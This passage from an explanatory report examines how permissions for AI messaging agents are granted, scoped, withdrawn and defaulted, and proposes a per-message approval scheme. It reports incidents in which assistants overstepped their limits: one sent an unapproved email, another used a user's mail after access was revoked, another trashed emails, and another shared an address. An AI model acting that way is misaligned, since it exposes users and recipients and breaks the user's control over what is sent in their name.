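Showing the date of the record and listing what the agent inferred are both reasonable proposals, but these experiments tested neither. A date such as "9 November 2024" is quick to read and would make many users stop and think. The list of inferences is less dependable, because the model can list only the assumptions it identifies. If it assumes that Sam and the user are still friends without identifying that as an assumption, it will leave it off the list. The extra choices, such as "Already told Sam", are also untested. That choice gives the user a quick way to correct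 the agent, which a plain refusal doesn't, and the agent could then take the message off its to-do list.

Hossain and colleagues recommend taking the details of an action from a trusted record of what the software will do, not from the agent's own description. For Sam's message, ordinary software can copy the number and text from the tool call and the date from the stored message. A model needs to write only the lines on inference and effect, and the user should be able to open the original messages to check them. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people, and they have not yet tested whether reviewers would catch one.

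A fuller prompt also takes longer to read. At 33 seconds per decision, as in their best version, forty replies would take 22 minutes, compared with 11 for the short description. Few users would keep that up every morning, and those who did might soon approve the long prompts as carelessly as the short ones. It makes more sense to save the fuller prompt for messages that disclose something private, commit the user to something or rely on an old record.

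## How long a permission lasts and how it is withdrawn

A user who is tired of prompts can often stop them by tapping "Always allow". This creates a *standing permission*, which covers later actions of the same kind. The user approves the message they can see and an unknown number of later ones that nobody has written yet. That number depends on what the software treats as "the same kind" and on whether the permission expires.

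### How one yes spreads

Suppose an agent asks to text "Running ten minutes late" to Priya, the childminder, and the user says yes. The software could save that answer in several ways.

| What the software saves | What the agent could later send without asking |
|---|---|
| This text to Priya, once | Nothing |
| Texts to Priya about running late | "Running two hours late" |
| Any text to Priya | "We won't need you after June" |
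| Any text to anyone | "Yes, you can borrow the car", to Tom |

Each row leaves out more of the original message than the one before. Only the first has an end date, so under the others the permission would still apply next year, when Priya may be working for another family. Most users would probably mean the second row, which is also the hardest to enforce because a simple gate can't judge what a text is about.

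The software has to leave some details of a message out of a permission, since a permission for identical messages would hardly ever apply. AgentScope's *Permission System*, a guide to a toolkit for building agents, describes rules that are almost this narrow. When a user accepts a suggested rule at a prompt, the software handles later identical calls without asking again. This suits a programmer who runs the same test many times a day. In messaging, an identical call would send the same text to the same person, which is quite likely to be an accidental duplicate.

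A product can show examples of what a saved rule would do, but these may not help much. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026) examined previews of rules for using an assistant's memory. Each preview showed one request the rule would allow and one it would block. On average, 3.2 of six possible rules still fitted both examples, and no preview was enough to identify the right one. In 36 of the 48 previews, all six rules would have blocked the second request, so that example did not help the user tell them apart.

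For the childminder, a preview might say that the agent may text Priya about a delay but may not post her number online, which is true of the last three rows in the table. The message "We won't need you after June" would be a much better example, because only some of the rules allow it. But even two well-chosen examples can't always show which rule applies, since two yes-or-no answers have only four possible combinations and there were six rules to tell apart.

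### Fixed rules and suggested rules

An ordinary "Always allow" button permits everything a tool can do. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used such buttons simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. The study compared an ordinary button with its own system, ConLeash, which limited what each permission covered. People chose "Always Allow" more often with ConLeash, but each choice permitted less.

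Sixteen people are too few for precise figures, but the design is sensible because it doesn't depend on people changing their habits. A messaging app could limit each permission to a single contact. A careless tap would then let the agent text Priya but not the whole address book, although the agent could still send Priya a message dismissing her.

A saved rule can also determine which requests the user sees. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name for comparing ways to involve users in permission decisions. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), Janus applies its saved rules first and passes only the calls they don't approve to a permission assistant that can consult the user. If a saved rule is too broad, the calls it approves never reach the assistant.

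Brigham and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a user's agent to forward the details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user knows whether that person is a relative. If the user approves the request for a cousin and accepts a suggested rule that relatives may have the details, the agent could later forward them to a relative nobody wanted to invite.

The researchers tested six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. They found that user input could greatly strengthen privacy and security, and that help from AI could reduce the user's mental effort. No design was best in every setting. Simulated users make such comparisons easier to run, but the results can't show whether real people would notice that a suggested rule was too broad.

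### Predicting the user's answer

A system can also learn from past choices and answer the next prompt itself. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked about 200 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of data the assistant asked to share with a tool, people could choose "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". The researchers then tried to predict these choices by combining OpenAI's o3-mini model with a method that learns from people who have made similar decisions.

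| Earlier queries the person had answered | Accuracy | Refused data the system would have shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

A system that shared everything would have been right 69% of the time, because people allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data. The full system would be right on about 85 of 100 similar requests. It would share about five things the user had refused and withhold about ten the user had allowed. When Wu and colleagues accepted only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

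The results were worse for messaging. Accuracy was 76.4% for requests involving a text-message tool, tied for the lowest among the tools the paper highlights. In the social domain, the system would have shared 23.3% of the data people had refused to share.

A more serious problem is that the researchers scored the system only on "always" and "never" answers. For the text-message tool, this excluded the 59% of answers that were "yes" or "no" with a request to ask again next time. The accuracy figures therefore measure only how well the system predicts settled preferences, but a messaging agent would also need to recognise when a preference isn't settled before it stopped asking.

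People's past choices also include mistakes. When the assistant asked for unnecessary data that people wrongly thought it needed, they shared it 78% of the time, so a system that predicts such choices accurately can still disclose too much. A system can also wrongly apply a person's habits in one area of life to another. One person was generally willing to share data about travel, health and their smart home but not about their finances or social life, and the system predicted this person's choices correctly only 49% of the time.

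Wu and colleagues studied data sharing, but mistakes in sent messages could do more damage. If the system wrongly refuses permission, a reply may go out late, but if it wrongly grants permission, the agent sends the message without asking the user, who may not find out before it sends another like it. For example, a builder might approve a text telling one client that work is running a week late. An agent that generalised from this might tell the next client that their kitchen is late because another client's was done first.

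One way to avoid such guesses is to tie each permission to a task. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, contrasts permission to make transfers with permission to transfer $100 to Bob. It proposes that giving the agent a task should authorise only the operations that the task implies. "Tell Priya I'm running late" would authorise one text to Priya, leaving nothing to withdraw afterwards. But this doesn't help with "Tell Priya whenever I'm running late", which the user wants to keep in force.

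### When a human agent's authority ends

Human assistants often work under permissions too, and the law has rules for when these end. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent's actual authority ends when the two sides agreed it would. It also ends, even if the principal says nothing, when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree to its acting. Section 3.10 lets the principal revoke the authority, even after agreeing not to, but the revocation takes effect only once the agent has notice of it.

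These rules don't bind software, but the rule on changed circumstances describes fairly well what a user would expect of an agent. Suppose that in March a user tells an agent, "Keep Dana up to date on the Hartley contract." Dana is the user's manager. In June, the user leaves for a competitor that is also bidding for Hartley's business. A human assistant who knew this would stop the updates at once.

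The agent may have plenty of evidence too, such as a resignation letter and a new email signature. But the instruction is still in its list of tasks, and the letter doesn't mention Hartley. The agent has to connect the two, and language models often miss such indirect effects, as they did with the broken leg and the cycle commute.

A separation is harder to deal with. The user may have given two instructions about a partner, Alex:

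- "Tell Alex whenever my travel plans change."
- "Tell Alex if I'm late to collect the children."

Once the couple has split up, the first instruction has probably lapsed, but the second may matter more. If the agent cancelled every permission involving Alex, it could leave two children waiting outside a school, and if it kept them all, it could tell Alex where and with whom the user is spending the weekend.

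A system that predicts permissions from past choices could do especially badly when the user changes their mind. If the user had approved messages to Alex for years, the system would treat that as strong evidence that they would approve another. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change with circumstances, for instance when the user stops trusting someone, and that users need a way to revoke earlier permissions.

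If the agent isn't sure the user still wants the travel updates, it can pause them and ask, because a late update rarely does much harm. It shouldn't pause the school message to ask, because waiting for an answer could cause harm.

Asking agents to look for changed circumstances is open to a reasonable objection, because an agent would have to search private messages to notice a separation, and some users would hate to have their email software ask about it. An end date avoids this. If a permission runs until 30 June, the agent doesn't have to work out whether the user has separated, and the user can renew the permission if they want to. This matches the other rule in section 3.09, under which authority ends as the two sides agreed. But if the couple separate a week into a three-month permission, the agent could keep sending travel updates for nearly three months.

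### Two complaints about Instinct

Users can also try to end a permission themselves. In August 2026, some users testing Instinct found that this did less than they expected. Instinct is an invitation-only assistant from Spear Street Technology that manages inboxes and books travel. Two testers complained separately, one about an email that Instinct sent and the other about emails that it kept.

Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, said that the AI assistant Instinct had "sent an innocuous email" on her behalf, as quoted in The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026). Instinct had not checked with her first. She said this broke her trust, and she disconnected her email, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026). Spear Street Technology has since said that it takes such complaints seriously and has changed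 Instinct to block certain actions.

The email seems to have done no harm, but Stanton's reaction was reasonable. She had learned that Instinct could write to people without asking her, and the next email might do harm. The company's reply, at least in the database's summary, does not specify which actions the company now prevents.

The AI assistant Instinct summarised the emails of Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, three hours after she had disconnected it from her Google account. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes this kind of problem as continued access to inboxes after users had revoked it. Vo gave a narrower explanation, saying that the Google connection was off but Instinct had kept copies of emails for later searches.

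AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026) supports Vo's version: the last stored email reportedly dated from before she disconnected. If Instinct had still been reading her inbox, anything that arrived in those three hours could have appeared in the summary. This suggests that Instinct was using copies it had kept. That is less alarming than a connection that can't be switched off, but Instinct was still using Vo's mail after she had withdrawn her permission.

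Captain Compliance, a blog on privacy law, describes a related complaint from Peter Yang, a product designer. Yang said he had told Instinct to erase the records it held from his Gmail account, and it would not. Yang said the team later added a setting for deleting data from outside services.

Deleting the emails may not end every use of them. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* reports that Instinct's terms gave it a broad, perpetual licence to train AI models on users' material, and that it could capture screen recordings and typing. According to Captain Compliance, products like this often exclude data obtained through Google's own connections from training, but it is less clear whether they exclude data from other sources. An email that Instinct captured from the screen might therefore have had less protection than the same email taken directly from Gmail.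 The version of Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) dated five days after the two incidents allows the company to use some of the information it collects to improve its services.

### Withdrawing access and deleting copies

Disconnecting an agent usually only stops it from fetching anything new. After months of use, it may have left traces in several places, and each needs its own remedy.

| What may remain | What the user has to do |
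|---|---|
| The connection to the mailbox | Disconnect the account |
| A standing permission | Change the setting or remove the rule |
| An old session with its own permissions | End or delete the session, if the product allows it |
| Copies of messages | Delete them from the agent's storage |
| Facts drawn from messages | Delete them from the agent's memory |
| Messages already sent | Contact the recipients, since nothing in the agent can undo them |

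Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it. Two of those six allowed changes only between sessions, so a user couldn't withdraw a permission while an agent was in the middle of a long job. Another two systems updated their rules from the user's answers but gave the user no way to prevent or reverse the updates, so a hurried yes could become a lasting rule.

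Commercial agents generally did better, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, was an exception. When Michael and Roesner tested it in mid-2026, they found no way within the app to take back permission to read or delete files in a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened. As far as the researchers could tell, the only ways to remove the permission permanently were to use the computer's own privacy controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

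The same design would cause problems in messaging. A user might reopen last spring's conversation to find a restaurant's name and unknowingly restore the agent's permission to text everyone who came to the dinner.

Withdrawing a permission has no effect until the software next checks the rules. Suppose an agent is sending forty replies and the user revokes its permission after the tenth. If the approval gate checks the current rules before every tool call, the eleventh reply doesn't go out, but if the software only loaded the rules when the session began, the agent may send all forty. Tasks that start automatically need the same check each time they run, or the agent could send a message in July under a permission the user withdrew in June.

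Deletion is harder for users to verify. Vo would not have known that Instinct had kept her emails if it hadn't used them. Other users could check by disconnecting an account and asking the agent about an old message. If the agent can describe the message, it still has the text or some record of it. If it can't, that proves very little, because its search may have failed.

Deleting the copied messages may also leave behind facts the agent saved from them. If the agent read Ana's text to her brother about her hospital tests, it may have saved "sister is having medical tests" as a separate fact, which would remain after her brother deleted the text. Ana can't delete the copied text or the saved fact, and she may not know that either exists.

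The simplest way to withdraw old permissions is to clear the agent's memory, but this can also delete limits the user has set. After separating from Alex, a user might clear the memory to stop the agent from telling Alex about travel plans. If the memory also held the instruction "Never give Alex my new address", that would be deleted too. Users therefore need a way to delete old messages and permissions while keeping the list of things the agent must not do.

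## Which defaults suit a messaging agent

Many users will never open the agent's permissions page, clear its memory or write a list of things it must not do. They will keep the default settings, so in practice the company that makes the product chooses their permissions. The defaults also apply from the first day, before the user has seen what the agent gets wrong.

### Five possible defaults

The strictest default for an agent with access to messages is *read-only*. The agent can find the electrician's number or summarise a group chat, but it can't write to anyone. This follows from *least privilege*, the old rule in computer security that a program should have only the access its task needs. With a read-only agent, Chris Boyd could have read his news digest in the agent's own window, and his contacts would have received none of its 500 messages. But the user still has to write every reply.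 Some security experts object even to reading. Paul Walsh told Sataua he would never build a tool that could read iMessages, because such a tool undermines the encryption that protects them.

Under a *draft-only* default, the agent also writes replies but leaves the user to send them. Eric Horvitz's advice that an unsure program should do less, but correctly, supports this default. So does OpenAI's guide *Complete tasks from messages*, which suggests a prompt that has the agent carry out a friend's request and then draft a reply in the same thread. If Instinct had been draft-only, Katie Jacobs Stanton would have found its email in her drafts folder. She called the email innocuous, so she might well have sent it herself and kept using the product. But a draft-only agent sends nothing while the user is busy, and a user who comes back to forty drafts may send them without reading much, as the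 doctors in the patient-message experiment often did.

*Confirming every send* is less work, because the agent brings each finished message to the user, who can send it with one tap. It protected people best in Yan's simulated day, but far from completely. Google's explanation for Gemini's text to an acquaintance in South Korea is that the user accidentally tapped "Yes" when Gemini asked for confirmation. If that is right, a draft would have been safer, because the user would have had to find it before sending it.

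The agent could instead *send freely to chosen contacts for chosen purposes*, such as telling Priya, the childminder, when the user is running late. Sood's suggestion that an agent should negotiate within a price range fits this default, since it sets the agent's limits in advance. In the keyboard sale, Matt Robb could have let Muse answer any buyer's questions about the keyboard but not accept offers or arrange visits. This default saves a lot of prompts, but someone has to set it up, and it is hard to enforce because ordinary code can check the phone number a message is going to but not the message's purpose.

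The most permissive of the five defaults is to *send freely and report afterwards*. Pattie Maes's email assistant worked this way when it was confident enough. The best argument for it, which Meta's executives made, is that people who have to approve everything stop reading what they approve. Summer Yue could have used a report to find and restore the emails her agent had trashed. But a report would have done little for Usman, the keyboard buyer, who had already driven home with his family.

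### What the products do

As of late 2026, messaging agents usually ask before sending, but products differ in how much permission the user can grant with one tap.

ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin asks the user to approve each message and its recipients. According to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's guide, the user can choose "Allow once" or "Always allow sending to this chat". The second option applies to one conversation rather than to every contact, but it covers anything the agent might write there, from "Running late" to a resignation. OpenAI warns that it "removes your final chance to review a message", as quoted in Stoll's *Your Friends’ Texts Could Soon Be AI-Generated*.

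To withdraw the permission, the user opens "Computer use" in the settings, selects "Manage" next to Messages and removes the chat. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a separate list of always-allowed apps in the same part of the settings, so a user who wants to remove all such permissions needs to check both.

For other connected apps, OpenAI describes four levels of permission.

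| Setting | Can ChatGPT read without asking? | Can it send without asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | No | No |
| Allow read actions | Yes | No |
| Allow low-risk actions | If it counts as low-risk | If it counts as low-risk |
| Allow all actions | Yes | Yes, where the app supports it |

OpenAI's wording suggests that "Allow low-risk actions" is the default. The company lists sending an email or a message among the actions that may need extra review, so most sends should still produce a prompt or a refusal. It offers "Allow all actions" only for some individual apps and accounts, not in the standard account-wide menu. This restriction is sensible because a user has to give up the prompts one account at a time.

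OpenAI's dots, agents that keep working between conversations, also ask for approval before sensitive actions, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, which describes a related product for teams, counts sending an email as a sensitive step. If dots use the same classification, they should ask before each email.

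The rule for spending money is clearer. On 13 November, OpenAI introduced a wallet that lets a dot pay for things. OpenAI's release notes, *Note de lansare* (2026), say that before each payment the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. A text message gets much less protection, even though a text accepting an early end to a lease can cost far more than buying a sweater.

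Meta's Muse offers "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always", and people who connect their email can limit Muse to reading it. An automatic reviewer called the Sentinel determines when else Muse must ask the user for permission. The keyboard sale suggests that "Allow Always" on Marketplace covered answering questions, handling offers and sharing addresses, which is far too much for a single permission.

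Gemini on Android showed a confirmation screen before sending a text when Asia Business Daily reported on it in January. After the Korean user's complaint became public, another user claimed that Gemini had suddenly tried to call the National Human Rights Commission. A confirmation default for messages should probably cover calls too, since nobody can check the wording of a call in advance.

Claude's iMessage extension has separate tools for sending texts, reading them, fetching unread ones and searching contacts. Anthropic's *Read and Send iMessages* (2026) says that the Mac asks for the user's permission before the extension can access Messages or Contacts. Those prompts don't cover individual texts, so Claude's own settings have to control them. If the three choices that Michael and Roesner found in Claude apply to this extension, blocking the sending tool would make the extension read-only,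 while "Always allow" would let it text anyone.

The separate iMessage plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a list of permitted contacts. Anthropic describes them as people who may reach the agent, but the list doesn't make the agent ask before replying to them.

### Whether ChatGPT could text people without approval

Soon after OpenAI released the Messages plugin, several outlets reported a fault in its approval prompt. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* said OpenAI had acknowledged that "certain tasks can disable the approval prompt". PhoneArena's *AI can now read your iMessages and reply on your behalf*, which cites The Next Web on another point, went further, saying that such tasks could send messages without the user's permission. Brittiney V's newsletter article *ChatGPT Can Now Read Your Entire Message History* (2026) said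 the approval step could fail with "certain scheduled tasks". OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor, called the fault a security flaw and classified it as an incident that had already caused harm.

According to iClarified's summary of a known issue from OpenAI, Messages may be unable to show the confirmation it needs to send if a task has "Full access" or the user has otherwise turned off approval prompts. OpenAI suggests switching to "Ask for approval" or "Approve for me".

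This fault seems to stop messages from going out, presumably because the plugin can't send without a confirmation that it fails to display. OpenAI's advice also suggests this, since a workaround helps someone whose message is stuck. If ChatGPT were texting people unasked, OpenAI would more likely have told users to turn the plugin off.

None of the four reports identifies a message sent without approval. The Next Web's sentence about the missing prompt may be accurate, but the later accounts seem to have added the claim that messages were sent. The summary of OpenAI's note isn't explicit that the message stays unsent, so a little doubt remains. Anyone with the plugin could check their own version by giving a task full access and asking ChatGPT to text their own number.

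### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

Governments and researchers have started to publish guidance on agents. In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting on AI safety that led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from AI companies and government safety institutes. Summer Yue of Meta, who had the trouble with her inbox three months earlier, was one of the contributors.

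A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, several of which apply directly to messages. Under least privilege, an agent should start with read-only access and get more when a task needs it. Interruptibility means there should be a stop command that works even if the model ignores it. Auditability means being able to check afterwards what the agent did, which requires a record of what it sent and why. For legibility and human oversight, people should be able to understand the agent's prompts and refuse its requests.

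The principles can conflict in an everyday product. A company could try to increase human oversight by asking users to confirm every message, and end up with users who approve everything. Least privilege is also hard to apply to a request like "Sort out the replies I owe", because the agent needs wide access even to find the messages that need replies. The main report describes itself as a consensus on research priorities, not a policy document, so companies don't have to follow it.

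Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. The messaging incidents fit this claim fairly well, since a daily limit on messages, a stop button or a separate permission for giving out an address could be built with existing methods.

### What the user can undo

Asking the user to confirm is most valuable before an action they can't undo. If an agent moves an email to the trash, the user can usually restore it until the provider empties the trash, but permanent deletion can't be undone. In Gmail, permanent deletion requires the full mailbox scope, which an agent that tidies an inbox doesn't need.

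Even so, an action that is easy to undo once can be hard to undo hundreds of times. Yue could have restored one trashed email in seconds, but with hundreds trashed and archived, she would first have had to work out which ones she wanted back. A default that makes the agent stop for review after moving ten emails keeps a mistake small enough to repair.

Sending is harder to undo. Some apps let the sender delete or edit a message afterwards, but the recipient may already have read it, perhaps in a notification on a locked phone. A correction helps if the agent got the time of a meeting wrong, but not if it told Ana's mother about the hospital tests.

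Reading can also have effects outside the agent. OpenAI warns that when its coding agent opens a thread in Messages, the app marks it as read. If read receipts are on, a friend may conclude that the user has seen a message and chosen not to answer. The user may also have been relying on the unread mark as a reminder. An agent that is only looking for something should therefore leave threads unread wherever the software allows.

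The same guide advises users to have the agent pause "before anything irreversible", such as placing an order or confirming a booking. This is good advice, but the pause is only an instruction in the prompt, so the agent can lose or ignore it. The examples are also all transactions, and some of those are easier to undo than a text message. Many restaurants will cancel a booking without complaint, but a user can't undo a message once the recipient has read it.

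### Sending after a delay

A short delay before sending gives the user time to cancel a message. The agent queues the message, tells the user when it will go out, and sends it then unless the user cancels. If the agent required approval instead, the message would not go out until the user approved it.

The earlier calculation of when to ask can show where this helps. Suppose a message is useful only if it goes out within the next hour, and there is a 60% chance that the user looks at their phone in that time. As before, answering a question counts as a loss of 1, failing to send a wanted message as a loss of 10, and sending an unwanted one as a loss of 100. If the user looks, they approve every wanted message but catch only half of the unwanted ones.

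| Option | Expected loss if the agent is 95% sure | Expected loss if it is 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Send now | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Send after an hour unless cancelled | 4.1 | 14.6 |
| Ask, and send only if approved | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| Do nothing | 9.5 | 8.0 |

When the agent is 95% sure, an immediate send has an expected loss of 5. With the delay, the user looks 60% of the time and catches half of the mistakes they see, which cuts the loss by 30%, to 3.5. The time spent looking adds 0.6, for a total of 4.1. Asking does slightly worse because the user doesn't answer 40% of the time, and a message they probably wanted is never sent.

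At 80%, the order changes and doing nothing is the best choice. The delay still lets most mistakes through. If the user always looked in time, asking and delaying would have the same expected loss. A delay therefore suits a message the user almost certainly wants, but it is a poor substitute for asking about a doubtful one.

The delay also gives the agent time to react to new messages, a benefit not included in the calculation. Five minutes after the agent queues "See you at one!", the friend may text to cancel. Software can hold any queued message when a new one arrives in the same thread and have the agent reread the thread, which protects the user even if they never look at the phone.

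A delay doesn't suit time-sensitive messages such as "I'm outside". It also protects nobody if it ends while the user is asleep, so the countdown should pause at night. A separate notification for every queued message would be nearly as tiresome as a prompt, so a single notice listing the next six messages would be better.

### A default for each message

Each of the five defaults is too strict for some messages and too loose for others. It would make more sense to choose a default for each message, based on the kind of action, how easily the user could undo it, the recipient, the record behind it and how clear the request is. The table below is a proposal that draws on the experiments and incidents, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

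| Feature | Send after a short delay, then report | Show the full message for approval | List it, with no send button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | Passes on something the user has already decided | Makes a new commitment, spends money or reveals something private | Reopens a matter the user has left alone |
| Reversibility | A second message would put a mistake right | A second message would not put it right | Even an apology would be awkward |
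| Recipient | Someone the user named, or chose for this kind of message | Anyone else, or a group | Someone the user no longer writes to |
| Record | Recent, with nothing newer against it | Older, but newer evidence supports it | Old, with no sign of what has happened since |
| Request | Makes clear who should hear what | Sets the task but leaves the terms open | Asks only for advice |

When features of a message point to different defaults, the agent should follow the strictest one. If four features point to sending and one to approval, the agent shows the user the message for approval. A points system would be more flexible, but a familiar recipient, a recent record and a clear request could together outweigh the fact that the message reveals a medical secret.

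In the last two columns, approval is for messages that the user probably wants to send but should check, and the list is for messages that the user may not want to send at all. For those, the agent puts a short question on the list and writes the message only if the user asks for it.

Ordinary code can check part of the table. It can compare a number with the user's contacts, read the date of a stored message and search the text for the user's address. These checks work even if the model has lost its instructions. A model has to judge whether a message makes a commitment, or whether a request is clear, and it will sometimes be wrong. Yan's classifier made mistakes even with tools, and individual messages are probably harder to sort. When the model is unsure, the message should require approval.

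### Three messages

| Message | Kind of action | Reversibility | Recipient | Record | Request | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming today's lunch | Passes on a decision | Easy to correct before lunch | Tom, whom the user named | This morning's texts | "Tell Tom I'll be there at one" | Send after five minutes |
| Answering a two-year-old invitation | Reopens an old matter | Awkward to correct | Maya, silent since 2024 | Nothing newer | "Sort out the replies I owe" | List it |
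| Sharing an address with a stranger | Reveals where the user lives | Impossible to correct | A new buyer | Today's listing | "Sell the keyboard" | Show it for approval |

The lunch message is the kind of work people want an agent for. The user has decided to go and has said whom to tell. The worst likely outcome is that Tom has already cancelled by phone and is confused by the text, which a second text would clear up. If Tom had only suggested lunch and the user had asked the agent to deal with the morning's messages, "yes" would be a new commitment, and the agent should show the user the reply before sending it.

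Maya wrote, "Come and stay some time." The user may have replied in person, or may have let the friendship go. The agent can't tell which from the messages, so it adds a line to the day's list: "In October 2024, Maya invited you to stay. Did you ever answer?" The choices are "Yes", "Write to her now" and "Leave it". If the user wants to write, the agent drafts a message and shows the whole text for approval. The user will probably want to edit it, because the agent doesn't know how to explain two years without a reply.

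The address is the hardest of the three, because a seller who supplies a pickup address expects buyers to learn it at some point. The table still calls for approval, since the agent can't take back an address once it has sent it. The prompt should name the buyer, give the agreed price and time, and state the effect: "This tells Usman where you live. He plans to come between 8 and 10 tonight." Robb would have seen at once that he was going to be out then. His approval should cover only this buyer and this sale. The agent could also offer to suggest a public meeting place, so that it wouldn't need to send the address.

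### The objection that it asks too often

Someone who asks an agent to handle their replies wants to think about them less. If it comes back with a list, a queue and several approval cards, they may reasonably doubt that it has helped, and may soon switch to "Always allow". A strict default that people turn off could protect them less than a looser one they would have kept.

The objection is right about single-tap settings that remove every check. But the proposal would take less of the user's time than it may seem to. Suppose a search finds forty messages, of which twelve are recent and routine, twenty are old and eight need approval. At the earlier rate of 33 seconds for a full prompt, approving eight takes about four and a half minutes, compared with 22 minutes for all forty. The twenty old messages appear in one list, which the user can review later or dismiss with a tap. The split is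 invented, and someone whose mail is full of offers and contracts would see more prompts.

People who get the same prompt every day also need a way to relax the default without turning off confirmation entirely. For the rest of the school term, for example, a parent could let the agent tell Priya about delays of up to an hour without asking first. The agent should preferably suggest this in a weekly review rather than on the approval card, because a user may accept anything that makes the card go away.

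The proposal doesn't suit everyone. A shopkeeper who gives a public address to strangers all day should be able to turn off that check immediately. A person hiding from a violent former partner may want a much stricter rule that stops the agent from sending their address to anybody. A default has to suit the people who never open the settings, and most of them probably need something between these two.

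A company could test versions of the table with real users to find out whether the agent asks too often. Counting refusals would not be enough, since people who have stopped reading the prompts may approve nearly everything. The company could also ask a sample of users the next day whether they were glad that a particular message went out. The agent can stop asking about kinds of messages that almost nobody regrets. If many people regret messages they approved, more prompts of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the agent should leave those messages as drafts.
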